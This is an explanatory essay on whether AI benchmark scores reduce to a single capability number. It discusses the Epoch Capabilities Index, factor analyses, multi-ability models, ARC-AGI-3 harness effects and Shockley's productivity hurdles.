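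Copying is different, because a million copies of an AI have the same ability profile as one. They can do far more work, but how much more depends on the cost of computing and on what else the work needs. In the search through 1,000 compounds, ten copies with ten laboratories could test ten well-chosen mixtures at once and finish in one week instead of ten, but with only one laboratory they would still need ten weeks. For the event with a 70% chance, copies that all forecast 70% would still have an expected score of 0.21.

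## Whether AI test scores reduce to one number

AI companies publish many benchmark scores with each new model, and researchers have begun to analyze these scores as psychologists analyze human test results. Scores on different benchmarks nearly always correlate positively, often more strongly than scores on human mental tests, so a single number summarizes them fairly well. These correlations don't establish that AI models have a single underlying ability, because companies train their models on many skills at once and newer models are better than older ones at almost everything.

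### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each AI model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A simple average wouldn't work because models have taken different tests, and a model that took only easy ones would have a high average. Benchmarks often become too easy within months or a few years, so an old model and a new one may have no benchmarks in common.

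Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- **C** is the model's capability.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%.
- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability.
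- **σ** is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. Models one and two units below the difficulty score 27% and 12%. If the slope is 3, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 95%.

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model A gets 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, so its capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard one's. The benchmarks are therefore four units apart in difficulty. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and got 50%, which means its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. B must therefore be two units more capable than A, and the formula predicts that it would get 98% on the easy benchmark.

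Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula didn't include dates, but the capability of the leading models still rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

The formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to put people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions on one scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that one ability and one difficulty often can't explain the answers, and that other versions of the theory use several of each. Ho and colleagues agree that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, but they chose the simplest version to see whether it would be useful.

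The formula predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average. But some of its errors form a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better.

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability score, which combines results from multiple benchmarks, with time horizons measured by METR, a research organization. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The capability score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

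### What a unit of capability means

The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 66% higher. But adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and GPT-5's capability would then be only 1% higher than GPT-4's. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 has about 150.

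Gaps between models are more meaningful, because moving the zero or changing the unit doesn't affect their relative sizes. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is nearly twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on either scale. But these relative sizes depend on the S-curve. A rise from 27% to 50% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 73% only because Ho and colleagues chose a curve that makes them equal. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that other curves would fit the scores just as well and would change the gaps. Such changes would preserve only the order of the models.

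Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale, since the same progress is linear in ECI units and exponential in minutes of time horizon. Ho and colleagues estimate that a model with capability C has a time horizon of e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. Capabilities of 1.60, 2.15 and 2.70, each a year of progress apart, correspond to about 4 minutes, 29 minutes and 3.6 hours.

A minute of human work is a real unit, unlike an ECI point, but treating it as a unit of capability has odd results. The essay gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI before it. Employers can still use time horizons to estimate the length of task an AI might manage, but time horizons can't show that intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

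The essay also questions whether the ECI's apparent acceleration in 2024 reflects faster progress. Around then, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. If the set of tests shifted toward what the newest models did best, progress would seem to speed up even if overall abilities kept improving at the same rate. The essay finds some support for this in the newer benchmarks' steeper slopes, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

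### How many numbers the scores need

The ECI formula assumes one dimension, so it can't show how many there are. Researchers have tried to count them using factor analysis and component analysis, the methods psychologists use on human tests.

Early studies found different numbers of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), according to the ADeLe Team, researchers who propose a different way of measuring AI. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), found one dominant factor. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-copies, and analyzed the scores of the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected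 four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

Some of the difference between AI models and people comes from the tests. Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so luck affects their scores less, which raises the correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. The lack of any test of spatial ability probably also made the general factor look stronger.

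More recent studies also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed Artificial Analysis data on how 156 models scored on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it explained more than 58% of the variance in each benchmark's scores.

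The share was lower in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where Greg Burnham analyzed the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from similar models. The first principal component explained about half the variance, much as in human test data, and all the main benchmarks had positive, fairly similar weights in it. It may have explained less than in the other studies because Burnham's set included tests of operating a computer, playing games and understanding video. Filling in missing scores this way may have made the benchmarks appear to agree more than they do.

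Burnham found one other component that might be real, though it was barely larger than the components he got from random data of the same shape. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model acts on its own, such as using a computer or doing office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

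AI models' scores on benchmarks of different kinds correlate almost as strongly as their scores on benchmarks of the same kind. When Epoch AI sorted about 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median rank correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. If mathematics and coding were unrelated abilities in AI models, the correlations across categories should have been close to zero.

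A general factor alone still doesn't fully explain AI test scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with six benchmarks. It measured how well each structure separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones in held-out data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A general factor alone scored 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. Six unrelated factors also scored 0.95, but they were the worst at reproducing the correlations between questions. The best description therefore includes both a general factor and narrower ones, as it does for people.

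### Models from different years

Comparing models from different years can produce a strong general factor even when there is none among models from the same year. Here is an invented example with two models from each of two years.

| Model | Year | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 2 | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the better coder is the worse writer, so the correlation between coding and writing scores is −1. Across all four models it is about 0.92, because both models from year 2 beat both models from year 1 at coding and writing. A component analysis of all four would attribute 96% of the variance to one general component. But C and D both total 150, so their totals wouldn't help a customer choose between them.

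Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested affects the correlations it reports. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. A benchmark that covers only models from the past year or so could more easily rank them differently from other benchmarks.

Krakauer measured the effect by removing each benchmark's trend over time. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. All the correlations stayed positive. Time therefore explains only part of the general factor, perhaps because companies release small, cheap models alongside their largest ones.

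He also analyzed models from separate periods, using four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

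Krakauer thinks the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% because companies stopped all following the same recipe of training larger models on more data, and some began to specialize in coding or long chains of reasoning. This is plausible, but the 64% comes from only four models. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, a sample of four models would give the first component about 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% is almost no evidence about whether a general factor is still there. The evidence for a decline is a little better with a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), where the share fell from 92% to 77% with seven models in each period. Krakauer's significance tests didn't confirm a second factor in any period he could test.

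He also argues that progress in one ability comes at the expense of others, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative when he removed the general component. The average of all ten was −0.24. But arithmetic explains most of this. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in a component, removing it leaves each model with scores that sum to about zero, so a model above zero on some benchmarks must be below zero on others. This alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that still correlated positively are more informative, such as competition mathematics with graduate science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), because they suggest narrower abilities beneath the general one.

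Whether to remove the time trend depends on the purpose. A customer choosing among this year's models needs the correlations within a year, but a forecaster who draws one line over many years needs to know whether abilities rise together, and removing the trend would discard that evidence. Scores on all five of Krakauer's benchmarks rose, by 9 to 34 percentage points a year. But companies try hard to improve on well-known benchmarks, so these five may not be typical of everything a model could learn to do.

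### One ability or many separate efforts

Burnham offers two explanations of why AI test scores rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a company that improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and a company has to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay for all the work.

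Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores, but they differ in what happens when a company improves one skill. Suppose a year's work on coding raises a model's coding score by ten points. In the deep world, the model's scores in nine other fields rise as well. In the contingent world they don't, so raising all ten scores would take about ten years' worth of work.

The best evidence for the deep explanation is the early success of large language models. Companies trained these models only to predict the next word in text, yet the models outperformed programs that specialists had designed for particular language tasks. Making the models larger improved many skills at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, reports that the dominant factor in benchmark scores appears to stand mainly for model size. Size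 is a real cause that engineers can change, and psychologists have not established any such cause for g. But text from the internet contains examples of many different tasks, so a larger model might just learn more separate skills from it. Size also accounts for only part of the general factor. The two correlated at 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's data, which corresponds to about 29% of the variance.

Burnham cites Claude as evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that a model carries out by itself, and its models became exceptional at those but not at advanced mathematics. He considers this only slight evidence, since the Claude component is barely distinguishable from chance. He gives more weight to the money that companies spend on specialized training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if training on one kind of task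 greatly improved the others, though companies might buy such data and still get large benefits elsewhere. Hardy and colleagues add that the training a model receives after its initial training on text can raise scores on some benchmarks while lowering them on others, which is hard to explain if only one ability matters.

AlphaGo was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models improved at many tasks without being trained specifically for them. Current models are probably somewhere between Burnham's two worlds, and the useful question is how much training on one task improves performance on others.

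Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have seen in training, and checking whether the results correlate with general capability. One difficulty he sees is that outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual. Another is that tests the best models fail get more attention than tests they pass, so the well-known unusual tests may be unrepresentative.

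Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to such a test, giving ten models three tests from neuropsychology in text and image versions. The models' average scores across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But their scores on matrix puzzles shown as pictures correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. In people, such puzzles are among the best measures of g. This suggests that a model's general capability need not include a skill that is central to the human general factor. With only about ten models, however, the true correlation for the picture puzzles could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, and the puzzles came from a public dataset that the models might have seen in training.

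A controlled experiment would separate the explanations more cleanly. Researchers could give one copy of a model extra training in coding, give another extra training in mathematics, and compare both with the original on tasks that involve neither. Both copies should improve on those tasks if one ability underlies performance on all tasks, and neither should if the abilities are separate. Correlations between finished models can't replace this experiment because their developers changed many things at once.

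The answer matters for forecasts even if all benchmark scores keep rising. Burnham sees no limit in principle to covering every task with training data. But in the contingent world each gain costs money, so progress would slow if investment did, and abilities that nobody pays for would fall behind. A trend line based on popular benchmarks would then predict those abilities poorly.

### What the benchmarks measure

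The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis works less well for AI than for people because it finds only differences between the models in the sample. If every model in a generation has an ability, or none does, that ability can't appear as a factor. Human abilities have a stable structure, while each generation of AI models has new strengths. The tests also have to cover the full range of abilities, and the team thinks Burnham's tests focused too heavily on reasoning and mathematics.

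Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have jagged profiles, meaning they are far above human level on some abilities and below it on others. The team also calls it inconsistent to believe both, but suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on writing and 10, 20 and 30 on planning. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one number describes all the differences between the models, yet every model is 40 points weaker at planning. A strong general factor among AI models therefore doesn't show that they are close to human level on everything, or that one will soon outperform people on everything.

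A test may also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns lists several ways a benchmark can fail. A model may have seen the questions during training, people may have marked wrong answers as correct, and a trivial change, such as a new name in an arithmetic problem, can shift the scores. Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model to the leaderboard explained about 9% of the differences relevant to its ranking, more than the model's basic design did. Averaging many benchmarks reduces errors specific to one, but not errors they share, such as those caused by training on widely available test questions.

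The ADeLe Team instead chooses the abilities in advance. Its method, ADeLe, uses 18 scales, including attention, several types of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. Written criteria specify how much of each ability a question requires, and a model's profile is based on its results on questions with different demands. The levels don't depend on which other models are in the sample, whereas an ECI score can change when Epoch adds new models or benchmarks.

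The team applied the scales to 14 existing benchmarks and compared the abilities that each benchmark's designers meant to test with those it did test. The overlap was at most 40%, and nine of the benchmarks had none. By this standard, a benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures, and a total score across many benchmarks may give some abilities much more weight than anyone intended.

The team also used the profiles to predict which questions 15 models would answer correctly. On kinds of task that the predictions hadn't drawn on, accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across models, on the same type of measure that Hardy and colleagues used. All the models were from early 2025 or before, and the team says the scales need updating for stronger ones. ADeLe also depends on judgment, since somebody had to choose the 18 abilities. The team accepts this and says the initial choice matters less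 than whether the scales predict performance on new tasks. By that test, 18 numbers are worth having when they predict something that one number can't, such as which questions a particular model will get wrong.

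## How close current AI comes to leading on every ability

Saying that AI leads on every ability means comparing it with people, and a single index is a poor way to do that. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, people trained in other fields got 22% right, slightly worse than guessing. By August 2026, the best AI model got 95%. On VPCT, a set of visual puzzles, three volunteers got nearly every answer right, but many AI models did poorly.

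In the ECI formula, a test-taker scores above 50% on a benchmark only if their capability exceeds its difficulty. If someone scores above 50% on the puzzles and below 50% on the science questions, their capability must be between the two difficulties, so the puzzles must be easier. If a model has the opposite results, the science questions must be easier. Each benchmark has only one difficulty, so the formula can't fit both sets of results, whatever slopes it uses.

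An AI policy research group ran into this problem when it added people to the index. To fit them on a single scale, it dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy, including VPCT, but doing so removed much of the evidence of where people were ahead.

### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the same group published a model in which each test-taker has four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark is

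score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

- **θ₁ to θ₄** are the test-taker's levels on the four abilities.
- **a₁ to a₄** show how much each ability counts on this benchmark. They are all positive.
- **d** is the benchmark's difficulty.
- **c** is the score that guessing would earn, such as 0.25 with four possible answers.
- **σ** is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI.

Suppose puzzles depend only on the first ability and science questions only on the second, with weights of 1, difficulties of 0 and no credit for guessing. A person with levels of 2 and −2 would score 88% on the puzzles and 12% on the science questions. A model with levels of −2 and 2 would get the reverse. The formula now fits both sets of scores.

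The group derived the four abilities from the scores, then named each after the benchmarks that depend on it most. It included nine tiers of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of domain experts. It extended the leading models' recent trend in a straight line to project when AI would overtake each tier.

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models, August 2026 | Projection |
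|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average humans, below experts | Reach domain experts by spring 2027, pass top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of chemistry and biology | Probably above every tier | Already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | About level with skilled generalists | Pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
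| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, but on old data | None |

AI's lead in science is less impressive than it sounds. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and people with PhDs in the field scored 43%, but the questions cover all of chemistry and each chemist knows only part of it well. The researchers think the gap reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. The human lead on older question-answering tests means even less, because nobody had run the tests that best define this ability on a model newer than mid-2024.

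A model with four abilities predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a model with one ability did, by about 1,000 units of log-probability, with a standard error of 33. But scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and with so little data, repeated runs of the fitting program found different sets of abilities.

The group added two assumptions to settle the matter. The first is that some tiers of people dominate others, so a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on all four abilities, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The second is that each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last, though the scores can override this assumption.

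The assumption about experts matters most for Fluid Intelligence, where the group had no expert scores on any of the three benchmarks that define the ability. It did have a score for skilled generalists, who solved 98% of the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Experts seem to rank above AI mainly because the model requires their rank to be at least as high as that of those generalists. This is plausible, but it means the date for AI overtaking experts depends partly on the assumption.

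Even with both assumptions, only six of the ten runs gave the results in the table. The other four produced the same abilities and fitted the scores equally well, but they placed people much lower on Agentic Capabilities and somewhat higher on Fluid Intelligence. If those four runs are right, AI will soon pass every tier of people at agentic work but hasn't yet caught up with the average person on puzzles. The human levels for agentic work come from only a few measurements, so the data aren't enough to determine which results are correct.

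The dates, like the shape of the ECI's trend, depend on the choice of scale. The group's 95% intervals extend years beyond the dates, in some cases to 2035. The group finished its work days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than its predecessors on the kind of puzzle where people had led longest.

### Ten abilities from the human hierarchy

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues first chose the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, then checked how AI did on each. Every ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

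| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven abilities account for the whole 30-point gain, and scores on the other three didn't change. Both models got zero for storing memories, which includes recalling yesterday's grocery list or applying a formatting rule that a colleague explained earlier in the week. On retrieval, both could produce ideas quickly but got zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Both got low marks for speed because, although they read, wrote and calculated fast enough, they were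 slow at tasks involving images or sound, or couldn't do them at all.

No ability can earn more than ten points, so excelling at mathematics can't make up the points lost for missing memory. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with nothing for memory storage and be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Full marks would also require much less than outperforming the best experts, because the standard for each ability is an educated adult.

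How close current AI comes to leading on every ability depends on which abilities are counted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left six physical or sensory abilities out of the human hierarchy. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that gives sensory and motor abilities half the total weight. A system with perfect cognitive scores but no sensory or motor skill would score 50% on that measure.

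These scores are also old. In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and researchers were using them as late as November. Reasoning has improved a great deal since GPT-5, so the zeros and near-zeros are now more useful as a list of abilities to recheck than as a description of the latest models.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

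The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at several reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
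|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score with the standard harness but makes almost no difference with the adapter. Keeping earlier reasoning seems to have mattered more than reasoning harder at each step. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

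On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is a very large gain. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW points out that those scores came from different harnesses.

Either score can be defended as the fair comparison with people. A human player remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning gives it a handicap people don't have. But people also decide for themselves what to remember, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games when it has to do the same. The standard harness is also the only one that treats every company's models alike.

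ARC Prize also counted the actions each player took. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI learned to finish the games.

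The result is awkward for Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests and expected machines to learn only marginally more efficiently than smart people. He could reply that the players were ordinary members of the public, and that Astra's training gave it much prior knowledge, which his definition of intelligence takes into account. But Astra used half as many actions as a typical person, which is more than a marginal gain.

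Scores still differed between harnesses in December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score without an adapter, at 81.2%.

AI has also passed the average person on an older benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. The best score in its annual competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and the average person gets about 60%. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says that its system worked without internet access. ARC-AGI-2 is one of the three benchmarks that define Fluid Intelligence in the four-ability model, so the model's dates for that ability may be too late. But the winning system was built for the contest, and a general-purpose AI might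 do worse under the same conditions.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation.

### Where people still lead

The most important remaining gap is probably lasting learning. Astra learned each game quickly, but the standard harness keeps its notes only until that game ends, whereas an employee keeps what they learn for years. Companies often work around this by putting everything relevant into the model's context window, the text it can process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this inefficient and expensive, and argue that it fails for tasks that build up days or weeks of context.

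Another workaround is to keep a complete record outside the model. Faisal describes a prize-winning paper by Alexis Fox and co-authors in which a model can write code to search everything it has seen and done. This may be enough for jobs that mostly require looking up past events. It replaces practice less well, because a mechanic with ten years' experience has skills as well as records. Neither the ARC-AGI results nor the 2025 memory scores show how well today's best models would learn a job over several months.

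AI models are also unreliable at recognizing the limits of their knowledge. This ability matters because a person who knows when to ask for help can be more useful than a better-informed colleague who never asks. GPT-5.5, which came after the models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, led several leaderboards but still had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*.

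There is less evidence on computer use. People who didn't know the software completed 72% of the desktop computer tasks in OSWorld. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims state-of-the-art performance at using computers and browsers. This is a company's claim about its own product, and a model could lead other models without outperforming people who know the software well.

AI-controlled robots have started to do physical work outside the laboratory. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. If errors are independent, a robot with that success rate would sort ten parts without a mistake about two times in three. Sorting parts is also a single repetitive job, while a factory worker can usually learn many others.

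Whether AI falls short on some abilities depends on the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, but the AI blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #196* in November 2026 that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing. Both judgments could be right, because a model can write as clearly and correctly as an educated adult and still be a poor writer by a demanding reader's standards.

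In the same post, Zvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. ARC Prize plans to focus its next benchmark on tasks that require new ideas, which it calls the "invention gap". If the proof holds up, that gap may already be much smaller in mathematics, where a computer can check each step, than in fields without such a check.

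There are also several rival models, and none leads on everything. In late November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed the rankings of Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall, while Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth overall but first at building web pages. A company can send each task to the best model for it, so for many purposes the best available score on each ability matters more than any one model's scores across all of them. Good's argument about self-improvement could also work with a team of models, if they can coordinate.

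### Whether the gaps are closing together

The four-ability model suggests that AI overtakes people on different abilities years apart. Every model since 2023 was above the human tiers on the science axis, while projections for when AI will overtake top human performers on puzzles go as late as 2028. This alone doesn't show that the abilities are separate, because people could have started with a bigger lead on some of them even if AI were improving on all of them together.

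The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are better evidence on that question. Mathematics rose by six points and reasoning by seven, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't rise. If one general ability had driven all the progress, those three should have risen at least a little. The marking is coarse, though, and could miss small improvements. For example, a model that hallucinated half as often might still get zero out of four.

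The gaps seem to be closing unevenly, some of them suddenly. AI has advanced fastest where a company can generate many problems and check the answers automatically, as in mathematics, coding and games. It has advanced more slowly where feedback takes weeks, requires a body or depends on taste. This pattern fits Burnham's contingent world, in which companies have to work on each ability separately, better than it fits his deep one. But improving memory could help with many tasks at once, and the ARC-AGI-3 results already show how much difference memory makes within a single game.

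### Benchmarks and real use

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that benchmark results rarely predict what an AI system can do in the real world. For example, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the data included the earlier problems.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether a system can cope with small changes to a problem. Mitchell describes an arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse.

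A system can even be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell cites a program that identified malignant skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions next to one. Psychologists who study babies and animals design control experiments to catch such mistakes, and Mitchell thinks AI researchers should do so more often.

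Mitchell also writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. The strong correlations between benchmarks don't contradict her, because even with them, a model that solves one problem may fail a slightly different version of it.

Her examples come from older models, and ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of the problems she describes. Its semi-private games are harder to memorize, and a player can't finish an unfamiliar game by picking the most likely of four answers. Yet Astra's score changed by more than 30 points with a different harness, the software around the model, so even a well-designed test measures the two together. A business that uses different software may get different results.

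Users also notice differences that don't show up in the scores. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, but in *AI #197* he judged Astra more intelligent than its predecessor and in many ways less useful. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is only one user's opinion, but it concerns whether a person gets more done with the model than without it, which a benchmark of separate tasks doesn't measure.

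## How separate abilities combine into results

Someone who knows a system's level on every ability still needs a formula to work out how much it will get done. If a system is 50% better than people at everything, it achieves 50% more than they do under one formula and about 26 times as much under another. The formulas also differ on whether fixing the last weak ability matters more than fixing the ones before it. Economists usually apply them to tasks rather than abilities, which matters because one weak ability, such as memory, can limit performance on many tasks.

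### Shockley's eight hurdles

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who later promoted eugenics, published a study of how much individual researchers produce. According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, he collected figures on papers and patents from his own laboratory, other large laboratories and university departments. Most researchers produced little and a few produced a great deal. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) reproduces the figures for Los Alamos, where 161 men published 258 papers between them in four years, and more than a third of the men published nothing.

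Shockley suggested that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: think of a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with any changes the journal wants. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, the researcher's rate of publishing is proportional to

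p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight hurdles will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26 times, as many papers as an average researcher. Someone who is 50% better at seven and half as good at the eighth will still publish about 8.5 times as many. Someone with no chance of clearing one of the hurdles will publish nothing. The lead anyone can have on a hurdle is also limited, because the chance of clearing it can't exceed 100%. If the average researcher clears a hurdle 80% of the time, nobody can be more than 25% better at it.

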